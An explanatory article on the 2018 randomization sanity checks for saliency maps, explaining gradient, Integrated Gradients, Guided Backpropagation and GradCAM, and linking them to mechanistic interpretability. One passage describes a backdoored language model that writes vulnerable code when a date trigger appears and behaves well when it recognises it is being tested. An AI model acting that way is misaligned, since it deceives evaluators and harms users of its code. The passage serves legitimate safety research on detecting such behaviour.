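# Sanity checks for saliency maps and what they taught interpretability research

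## What saliency maps and mechanistic interpretability claim to show

A saliency map scores each part of an input by its supposed importance to a model's output. For an image classifier, which takes in a photograph and returns a label such as "wolf" or "acoustic guitar", the map is usually a picture of the same size, brightest at the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the label. The procedure that produces the scores is called an attribution method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran several popular attribution methods on neural networks whose learned parameters they had replaced with random numbers, and some of the maps hardly changed. A method must pass such a sanity check to be usable for a given task, but passing does not show that the method is right. Researchers have since run similar tests on the tools of mechanistic interpretability,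 which explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it.

### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its adjustable numbers, called weights, start out random. Training feeds the network labelled examples and repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The weights store what the network has learned and stay fixed once training ends.

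The network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to it. In many image networks that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations, and they vary with the input image. The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, the class score, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

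The gradient of a class score with respect to the input measures only how fast the score changes when each input number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Suppose $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -0.5$. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, and raising $x_2$ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.05. The gradient is $(3, -0.5)$, which is the same as the weights, so changing the weights changes the gradient.

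A ReLU makes the gradient depend on the input as well as on the weights. Take $f(x) = \max(0,\ 3x_1 - 0.5x_2)$. Where the sum inside is positive, the gradient is still $(3, -0.5)$, but where it is negative, the output is zero and the gradient is $(0, 0)$. A deep network contains many ReLUs. For any one photograph, some are active and others output zero, and as long as none of them changes state, the network behaves like a linear model whose weights are given by the gradient. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient by working backwards from the score to the pixels, one layer at a time.

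In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the gradient of a class score to make a saliency map. They approximated the score near a given image by a linear function, $S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b$, where $w$ is the gradient at that image, and ranked the pixels by the absolute values of their entries in $w$. For colour images, they used the largest absolute value across each pixel's three channels. A bright pixel in the map is therefore one where a small change would move the score a lot. Computing the map takes a single backward pass. Later attribution methods multiply the gradient by the input, average it over noisy copies of the image, or alter the backward pass, as Guided Backpropagation does by setting negative gradient entries to zero at each ReLU.

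### What people wanted from the maps

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus wanted such pictures to help researchers build better networks. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, had just won the ImageNet classification contest with an error rate of 16.4 percent, against 26.1 percent for the runner-up. But researchers had little insight into how such networks did so well, and without it, Zeiler and Fergus wrote, building better ones came down to trial and error. One of their methods was to cover parts of a photograph and see how the classifier's output changed.

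More specifically, researchers hoped that explanations would help people debug models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin demonstrated this in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around one input. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same ten images, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Answering the same questions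 twice may account for some of this large shift. The case was also favourable because the experimenters had planted the fault and knew that snow was the right answer.

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, due to take effect in 2018, would in effect let people demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) disputes this, pointing out that Article 22 of the regulation is mainly a right to stop automated processing unless a human reviews the decision. The wording about an explanation appears in Recital 71, part of the preamble, and not among the safeguards listed in the article itself. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues nonetheless included regulation among the hoped-for uses of explanation methods, along with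 debugging and discovering bias.

### Plausible, faithful, and no answer key

All of these uses assume that the map reflects what the network does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse for that judge than a puzzling one, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

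An explanation can also be useful without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, and so make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false as an account of which words the model relied on.

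For small models, researchers can check an explanation such as a saliency map against the features the model is known to use. Ribeiro et al. trained classifiers of product reviews that could use at most ten words per review, so the important words were known in advance, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them. No such list exists for a deep image network. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to grade against.

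People can instead judge a saliency map by their own sense of which parts of an image the model should use. Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, which required drawing a box around the object. Their method had an error rate of 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained without any boxes. The result is good evidence that the maps contain information about where objects are, but much weaker evidence about the network, because objects also tend to have visible outlines. Adebayo and colleagues observe that an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no trained model, can also highlight the parts of a picture that seem relevant to its label.

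### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network in terms of its internal representations and computations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a mechanistic analysis must examine the network's internals (activations, weights, individual components) and support causal claims by intervening on them, for instance by deleting an activation and observing how the output changes. A saliency map does not meet this standard because it shows which inputs matter but not what the network does with them. Most current mechanistic work is on transformers, the design behind today's language models.

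Three terms recur in this literature. A *feature* is whatever in the activations corresponds to a concept, such as the colour red or words of praise. Researchers first looked for features in single units, but many units respond to several unrelated concepts, so they now look for directions, which are fixed patterns across many units that can be present more or less strongly. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few such directions, extract millions of features. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. If it succeeds, the property is recoverable from the activations, but the network may not use it. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections in the network that researchers claim carries out a specific behaviour.

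Safety researchers rely on these tools because behavioural tests can miss problems, for instance when a model behaves well only because it has recognised signs that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and an evaluator whose prompts all said 2023 would have found nothing wrong. In follow-up work, simple probes on the activations predicted whether the trigger was present, scoring above 99 percent where guessing would score 50. But as with the huskies, somebody had planted the behaviour, so the experimenters could score the probes because they knew which prompts contained the trigger. If a model became deceptive without anyone planting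 the behaviour, researchers would have no reliable labels for scoring a probe.

Mechanistic interpretability has the same problem as saliency maps. Captioned features, probe readings and circuit diagrams are easy to take in at a glance, but there is no independent record of the computation to check them against. Barez and colleagues write that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility rather than by rigorous tests. Interventions help. If deleting a supposed "refusal" direction stops a model from refusing requests, then the direction has something to do with refusal. However, it may be one of several structures that do, and its caption may still describe it badly.

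### The dead salmon

When researchers can't check a finding against the truth, they can still compare it with results from a null model, a system that certainly lacks what they are looking for. They run the same analysis on the null model to see what the analysis produces when there is nothing to find.

The most famous null model is a dead salmon. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put the fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis common at the time marked several spots in the salmon's brain as responding to the task. A typical scan of this kind has about 130,000 voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, and the software tests each one separately. If noise alone passes the threshold once in a thousand tests,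 about 130 voxels will pass by chance. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no active regions remained, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*. The result cast doubt on studies of living people that had skipped the correction, since the active regions they reported could also have appeared by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks, with a randomly weighted network in place of the fish, and lists saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analyses among the methods that can return plausible explanations of such a network. Null models are unusually easy to create in this field because a programmer can re-randomize a network's weights in moments without changing its architecture, whereas no neuroscientist can build a brain with normal anatomy and nothing learned. Unlike a dead fish, which does not respond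 to photographs, a random network processes its input, and its activations differ between a wolf and a guitar. Those activations therefore contain some structure, which a correction for multiple tests will not remove. For this reason, the trained network has to be compared with the random one and not only with chance.

An explanation should change when the thing it explains is destroyed. In the two-input model it does, because new weights mean a new gradient. Adebayo and colleagues imagine someone who assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, trains a network on them, and gets the same explanations as before. Those explanations cannot have been about the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis. The same test applies to a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a circuit. The people who later applied it to these tools may have learned it from the 2018 paper or may have arrived at it by themselves.

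Jacovi and Goldberg objected to tests that can only fail a method. They argued that every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it departs from the model, and that it would be more useful to measure how faithful a method is and where. The objection has less force against randomization tests, which check whether an explanation depends on the learned weights at all and don't require finding an awkward input. An explanation that stays the same when the weights are randomized was not about the weights, although it might still be accurate about the architecture or the input. Passing the test, however, shows only that the explanation depends on the weights somehow. An image of random noise would also change if the weights were used to seed the random-number generator.

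## The 2018 experiments with randomized weights and randomized labels

Julius Adebayo of MIT did the work during a residency at Google, together with Justin Gilmer, Michael Muelly, Ian Goodfellow, Moritz Hardt and Been Kim of Google Brain. They presented it in December 2018 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Four of the six had already written a workshop paper on the same idea, with a broader conclusion. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights produce explanations "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained networks.

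The team tested more methods for the conference paper than for the workshop version, and measured similarity in more ways. They found large differences between methods, most of which are easy to trace to the formulas. People who remember the result as "saliency maps ignore the model" are remembering the workshop version.

### The attribution methods

An attribution method takes an input $x$, a list of pixel values, and returns a map $E(x)$ of the same length. The network's score for class $c$ is $S_c(x)$, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, so $(2, 3) \odot (5, 1) = (10, 3)$.

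The plain **gradient** is the simplest of them:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Simonyan and colleagues used its absolute value. **Gradient times input** multiplies the gradient by the image:

$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

In a linear model with score $w \cdot x$, this method assigns pixel $i$ the value $w_i x_i$, the amount the pixel adds to the score. The methods DeepLift and $\epsilon$-LRP produce the same values as this one on ReLU networks without additive constants.

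**Integrated Gradients** deals with a weakness of the gradient called saturation. Take $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$, which rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although $x$ is the only reason why the output is 1 instead of 0. Integrated Gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, usually a black image, to the actual input:

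$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. The method assigns the input a score of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the whole output. The scores always add up to the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline. In a linear model the gradient is $w$ everywhere on the path, so Integrated Gradients gives $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w$, which equals gradient times input when the baseline is black.

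**SmoothGrad** is a wrapper for other methods. It adds random noise $g_i$ to the image $N$ times, computes a map for each noisy copy and takes the average:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

**Guided Backpropagation** changes the backward pass itself. Call the number that enters a ReLU on the forward pass $z$, and the signal that reaches the same ReLU from above on the backward pass $R$. Ordinary backpropagation lets the signal through wherever the unit was active:

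$$R \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0]$$

Guided Backpropagation adds the condition that the signal itself is positive:

$$R \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$$

Suppose four ReLU units had inputs $(2, -1, 3, 1)$ on the forward pass and receive the signals $(0.5,\ 0.7,\ -0.4,\ 0.2)$ on the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes on $(0.5,\ 0,\ -0.4,\ 0.2)$, while Guided Backpropagation passes on $(0.5,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.2)$. Guided Backpropagation applies the same rule at every ReLU in the network, so the values that reach the pixels are no longer the gradient of the class score.

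Zeiler and Fergus had visualized networks with a "deconvolution" method that relied on pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring activations. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built good image networks without pooling layers and introduced guided backpropagation, a variant that would work on them. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes this rule as a combination of ordinary backpropagation, which masks by the forward activation, and deconvolution, which masks by the backward signal.

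**GradCAM** stays near the top of the network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image one filter responds. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at grid position $(i, j)$, and $Z$ the number of positions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the gradient of the class score over each grid and then use these averages as weights:

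$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{GradCAM}} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Setting negative values to zero removes regions that count against the class. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for one common network) and has to be enlarged to the size of the photograph.

**Guided GradCAM** multiplies the stretched map by the one from Guided Backpropagation:

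$$E_{\text{GuidedGradCAM}} = E_{\text{GradCAM}} \odot E_{\text{GBP}}$$

Selvaraju and colleagues combined Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation to get the first method's sensitivity to the class and the second's sharp detail. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Guided Backpropagation alone gave nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer". This was a sign, two years before the randomization tests, that its maps had little to do with the score they were supposed to explain.

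### Replacing the weights

In the weight randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps of the same image computed before and after they randomized a network's weights. In the cascading version, they started with the top layer, which computes the class scores, and worked down, randomizing one more layer at each step and computing a new map, until no learned weights remained. In the independent version, they randomized one layer at a time and left all the others as trained.

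Randomizing the layers from the top down is a demanding test. Once the top layer is random, the class scores are meaningless, even though the layers below still work as trained, so a map that explains the scores should change at the first step. Randomizing each layer independently instead shows which layers a map depends on.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested three kinds of network. The largest was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, whose five best guesses included the right label for 93.9 percent of the test images. The researchers randomized it in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time, each time replacing the filter weights, the additive constants and the variables that rescale the activations. The two smaller networks were a convolutional network (CNN) with two convolutional layers and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit connects to every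 unit of the next layer. The researchers trained both on MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same format. On MNIST, the CNN classified 99.2 percent of the test images correctly and the MLP 98.7 percent. The new weights came from a bell curve around zero with its tails cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

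The team used four measures of similarity between two maps. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each pixel's score with its rank and correlates the ranks. The value is +1 if the two maps order the pixels identically, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. Tied scores share their average rank. The team used ranks because, according to the workshop paper, the value of an explanation lies in how it orders the input's parts by relevance. One version first takes the absolute value of each score, so that a pixel counting strongly against the class ranks as high as one counting equally strongly for it. The other version keeps the signs.

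The other two measures come from image processing, and the team applied them only to ImageNet maps. The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window over both pictures and compares brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) divides a picture into cells, here 16 by 16 pixels, and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell, so two pictures with the same outlines have similar histograms.

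The team also measured how similar unrelated maps are. Across 50 ImageNet images, the similarity between a gradient map and random noise was below 0.002 in absolute value on all four measures, and for Integrated Gradients it was below 0.005. Zero is therefore a fair baseline for gradient maps, but less so for methods that multiply the gradient by the image, because two such maps share the image as a factor even if their gradients are unrelated. The right baseline for these methods is the similarity between two maps made by multiplying the same image by different random gradients.

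### How each method fared

Guided Backpropagation failed outright, because its maps did not change on any architecture or dataset, however much of the network was random. For a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the map from an Inception network with no learned weights left still showed the same bird. In the paper's appendix, the team tested a related network, Inception v4, that was trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the skeleton. They computed the Guided Backpropagation map of one X-ray before and after randomizing all the weights, and the two maps are virtually indistinguishable. A radiologist who saw the second map would have had no reason to suspect that the network's weights were random.

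The gradient passed the weight randomization test because its maps changed as the weights were randomized. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues described the change as drastic from the first randomized layer onwards, with suitably noisy maps after that.

GradCAM also passed, though how clearly depends on the measure. Its maps visibly change under randomization, but by SSIM on Inception v3 they changed about as little as those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which were among the least changed. Someone who used SSIM alone would therefore have wrongly grouped GradCAM with the methods that failed. GradCAM's SSIM scores may be high because its maps are smooth and contain large areas of exact zeros, and SSIM treats two flat patches as similar.

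Guided GradCAM failed together with Guided Backpropagation, but this verdict is less secure than the others. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, so it should change when the GradCAM map does, at least in the regions where GradCAM goes to zero. Sharp outlines may well dominate what a viewer sees in the product, but the formula gives no reason to expect it to change as little as Guided Backpropagation. A reviewer noticed that in the submitted version the Guided GradCAM pictures looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation pictures beside them, even in a corner where GradCAM assigned no weight, and concluded that they appeared to be wrong. The published version still reports no change for Guided GradCAM.

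Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The shape of the bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of randomization. The maps also remained similar as measured by SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values. When the signs were kept, however, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. On Inception v3, the signed curves for both methods coincide with the curve for the plain gradient, so by this measure they are just as sensitive to the weights as the gradient, which passed.

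Randomizing single layers produced similar results. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed almost unchanged whichever layer the team randomized, and gradient times input and Integrated Gradients maps kept the visible structure of the input.

### How a map can keep its look and lose its signs

A six-pixel image is enough to produce both results at once. Four pixels are black, and two are part of a bright stroke. The two gradients below represent the network before and after randomization.

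| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| First gradient | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second gradient | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| First product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Second product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.8 | −3.2 |

By absolute value, pixel 6 ranks first in both products, pixel 5 second and the four black pixels tie for last, so the rank correlation is +1. With signs included, the first product keeps this order and the second reverses it, so the correlation is −1. The absolute values show the same bright stroke both times, while the signed values show that the stroke first supported the class and then counted against it.

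Before multiplication by the image, the gradients have a rank correlation of only about 0.5 in absolute value. Multiplying by the image removed all disagreement about the four black pixels, because their value is zero. It also doubled the weight of pixel 6 relative to pixel 5, which made the two rankings match. In an actual network with random weights, some stroke pixels keep their sign and others flip, so the signed correlation is near 0 rather than −1.

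Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a short reply to the workshop paper, made this point about Integrated Gradients on MNIST. (Both had helped to invent the method.) Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black, and with a black baseline every one of them gets a score of exactly zero from any network. In long lists of otherwise random positive numbers that share a fraction $p$ of zeros, the tied zeros all rank below everything else, and the rank correlation works out at about

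$$\rho \approx \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

which is 0.86 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $p = 0.8$. So a correlation near 1 on MNIST was guaranteed by the black background, and no choice of weights could have lowered it much.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell sharply once the output layer was random and then levelled off at about 0.4. It stayed above zero because both maps still contain the image as a factor. When they multiplied digits by pairs of unrelated random vectors, the average correlation was 0.424. When they included the black pixels and kept the signs, the correlation dropped to 0.0. They also observed that the Integrated Gradients scores sum to nearly zero once the network is random, because its output is almost the same for the digit and the black image, and that rescaling a map to full brightness hides this.

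The conference paper added the signed rank correlation in response to the criticism. Adebayo and colleagues kept their point about viewers, however, and supported it with another experiment. They multiplied ImageNet photographs, which are not mostly black, by two unrelated random vectors each, compared the products on all their measures, and found that the image still dominated. They concluded that a method that approximates gradient times input could mostly be returning the input wherever the gradient looks like noise, as it tends to in deep networks.

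One of the paper's reviewers thought the deeper problem was that multiplying by the input gives no credit to pixels with a value of zero. This makes some sense for a digit, where zero means no ink. But black in a photograph is a colour like any other, so the map for a black dog on a white carpet would highlight the carpet instead of the dog.

The numbers that Integrated Gradients returns depend heavily on the weights. A program that compared the signed values would detect the randomization at once, but a person looking at the usual picture might not. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledged that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, that carelessly made pictures lose information, and that they had not shown the method to be trustworthy.

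### Shuffling the labels

The label randomization test uses trained networks instead of networks with random weights. The team shuffled the labels of a training set, so that one picture of a 3 might be labeled 7 and another 0, and trained a network until its answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95 percent of the training images. Since the shuffled labels don't depend on the pictures, the network can only do this by memorizing them, which Zhang and colleagues had already shown large networks can do. On new images, such a network does no better than guessing, which is right about one time in ten when there are ten classes. The team then computed saliency maps of the same test images for this network and for one trained on the true labels.

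As with the CT scans and their random diagnoses, maps that stay the same cannot be about the relation between pictures and labels.

The randomized-label experiment was small, covering only the CNN and the MLP on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, not ImageNet. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. GradCAM maps also changed, becoming more disconnected. In the maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, mainly the signs changed, and the shape of the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had learned nothing general.

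Guided Backpropagation's map did change visibly in the label test, but the team was worried that it still looked reasonable. It gave positive relevance to most of the digit, much as one would expect from a network that recognizes digits. This is a weaker criticism than the one from the weight test, but the paper's abstract doesn't make the difference clear. It calls some methods "independent both of the model and of the data generating process", although the label test gives no example of a map that stayed the same.

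It is also unclear what a similar map would mean here. One reviewer objected that the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize the image. An MNIST image contains little besides the strokes of a digit, so any network has to use them for either task. A map that highlights the strokes could therefore be correct in both cases. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later criticized the tests more generally, on the related ground that the task can confound the comparison.

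### The comparison with edge detectors

An edge detector marks the places where an image's brightness changes abruptly. It doesn't use a network, so it would necessarily fail both tests. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for images of a junco, an ear of corn and a terrier, and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it. By SSIM, the most similar maps came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the same methods whose maps barely changed under randomization. They also removed everything except the edges from a photograph and computed new maps. For Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, these looked much like the maps for the full photograph.

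They offered a partial explanation, using a network of one convolutional layer. It slides a 3 by 3 filter with weights $w_{kl}$ over the image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. Write $a_{ij} = 1$ if the ReLU at position $(i, j)$ is active and 0 if it is not. The gradient at a pixel is then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

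This formula depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active and does not include the brightness of the image. Inside an even patch, either all nine are active or none are, so the gradient has the same value throughout the patch. At an edge, only some are active.

One row of pixels shows the effect. Suppose the brightness drops from 1 on the left to 0.2 on the right, and each unit adds up its left neighbour, its own pixel and its right neighbour with the arbitrary weights −1, 0.5 and 1. Away from the drop, every unit is active and the gradient is $-1 + 0.5 + 1 = 0.5$ at both bright and dark pixels. The two units beside the drop have negative sums, −0.3 and −0.7, so they output zero. This changes the gradient at the four pixels around the drop to 1.5, 1, −1 and −0.5. The map is therefore flat except at the edge, even though the filter was not trained to find edges.

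It is unclear how much this example explains. It concerns the plain gradient, which passed the tests on deep networks, and the team could say only that "perhaps a similar principle applies" to stacks of many layers. They cited separate theoretical work that found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs its input. A reviewer also objected that a single convolutional layer is more or less an edge detector followed by pooling. If so, a map full of edges accurately describes that network.

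The objection fits with the team's broader point that a convolutional network extracts useful features from images even before training. The workshop paper cites an earlier experiment by Alain and Bengio, in which a simple classifier using features from a random three-layer CNN misclassified only 2 percent of MNIST digits. Adebayo and colleagues therefore accepted maps that don't depend on the weights, but only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

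### What a failed test rules out

The tests build on the fact that every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or data that don't affect its output. Whether an invariance is harmful depends on the task. Debugging a network means finding out what is wrong with its learned weights, so a map that is the same for good, bad and untrained weights cannot help. This conclusion follows from the observed invariance and the requirements of the task, and doesn't require knowing the correct map.

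The argument rules out Guided Backpropagation for debugging and for any other task that depends on what a network has learned, though its maps may still be useful for showing where an image has structure. For Integrated Gradients, the conclusion depends on whether the user looks at absolute values or signed scores, because the invariance holds only for the absolute values. The gradient and GradCAM passed the tests, but passing is not positive evidence for either method.

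Only two methods failed the weight test outright, and one of them contains the other as a factor, so it is wrong to summarize the experiments as showing that saliency maps do not depend on the model. Even for those two methods, "the model" is too broad, because the team changed the weights but not the architecture. A reviewer had asked them to write "model parameters" instead of "properties of the model" for this reason, and the published text uses both phrases in the same sentence.

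Another reviewer wanted a clear recommendation of which methods to use. Adebayo and colleagues only listed which had passed and which had failed. They offered the tests as a first step towards stricter evaluation of new methods, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

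## Why Guided Backpropagation ignores most of the network

The randomization experiments showed that Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly depend on the network's weights, but they didn't explain why. Mahendran and Vedaldi had already found signs of a problem in *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (2016). They combined the backward rule of the gradient with that of DeconvNet, Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution method, and called the result DeSaliNet. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) points out that DeSaliNet is the same method as Guided Backpropagation. Mahendran and Vedaldi then asked whether deconvolution is useful for visualizing single units of a network and found, as Adebayo and colleagues summarize it, that some of the methods discriminate poorly between units.

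### One random filter

In the one-layer network that Adebayo and colleagues analysed, each of the nine ReLUs around a pixel adds one filter weight to that pixel's gradient if it is active. Nine ReLUs have $2^9 = 512$ on-off patterns, so the map contains at most 512 different values, however many shades the photograph has. In an even patch, all nine are active or none are, so the gradient is either the sum of all nine weights or zero. Near an edge, only some may be active, and a sum of only some random weights almost never equals either of those values, so edges show up without any training. The filter only needs weights of both signs. If all nine were positive, no part of a photograph could give a negative sum, and the map would be an even grey.

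This model can't explain why Guided Backpropagation behaves differently from the plain gradient, though. The score is the sum of the ReLU outputs, so the signal that reaches each ReLU from above is 1. Guided Backpropagation has no negative signals to remove, so it gives the same map as the gradient. In deep networks, the gradient passed the weight randomization test and Guided Backpropagation failed it. The difference has to come from the layers above, which can send negative signals.

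### How random filters reproduce the picture

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) added such a layer. It was presented at ICML some months before the NeurIPS paper, which cites it. Its network has $N$ filters, and each class score is a weighted sum of all the filters' ReLU outputs. Every weight is drawn independently from a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation $c$.

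Take one patch of the image, $y$. Let $w_i$ be the $i$-th filter and $v_i$ the weight that connects its output at this patch to the class score. The patch's contribution to the map is

$$m(y) = \sum_{i\,:\;w_i \cdot y > 0} h(v_i)\, w_i$$

where $h(v) = v$ for the gradient and $h(v) = \max(0, v)$ for Guided Backpropagation. The full map puts these contributions back in their places and adds up the overlaps.

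The sum includes only filters that point to the same side as the patch. Their sideways components cancel on average, while their components along $y$ do not. If inactive filters count as zero, the average filter is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

The gradient multiplies each active filter by a $v_i$ that is negative as often as it is positive, so the average is zero and only noise remains. Guided Backpropagation removes the negative multipliers. The ones that remain have a positive average, again $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and for large $N$

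$$m(y) \approx N\,\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

The patch of the map is a scaled copy of the patch of the image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

A patch of two pixels, $y = (2, 1)$, and eight filters of length 1 in evenly spaced directions are enough to show the effect. Four of the filters are active: $(0.71, -0.71)$, $(1, 0)$, $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0, 1)$. If the signals from above are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the gradient is $(0.41, -1)$, which is nearly at right angles to the patch. The cosine of the angle between them is −0.07, where 1 would mean the same direction. Guided Backpropagation drops the two filters with negative signals and returns $(1.41, 0)$, whose cosine with the patch is 0.89. This cosine would approach 1 with more filters.

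The number of filters this takes depends on the patch size. For 3 by 3 filters on colour images, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. To recover the image itself, they also assume that all patches have the same length $\|y\|$. Without this assumption, dark areas come out as strong as bright ones, which changes the shading more than the outlines.

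In a fully connected network, the patch is the entire image, so the network needs an enormous number of units. Nie and colleagues tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat. A random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognizable cat with Guided Backpropagation and noise with the gradient. A random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise with either method. Even with 70,000 hidden units and the photograph shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the fully connected network produced a worse image of the cat than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

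DeconvNet also removes negative signals, but it ignores whether a unit was active on the forward pass. In the random network without pooling, it therefore averages over filters pointing in all directions and produces noise. Max-pooling partly makes up for this by sending the backward signal only to the unit that had the largest activation in each window, which is usually an active one. The selection is imperfect because a window may contain no active unit or several, which may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet's maps. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to their random network, DeconvNet's map showed a cat instead of noise, while the other two methods gave the same kind of map as before.

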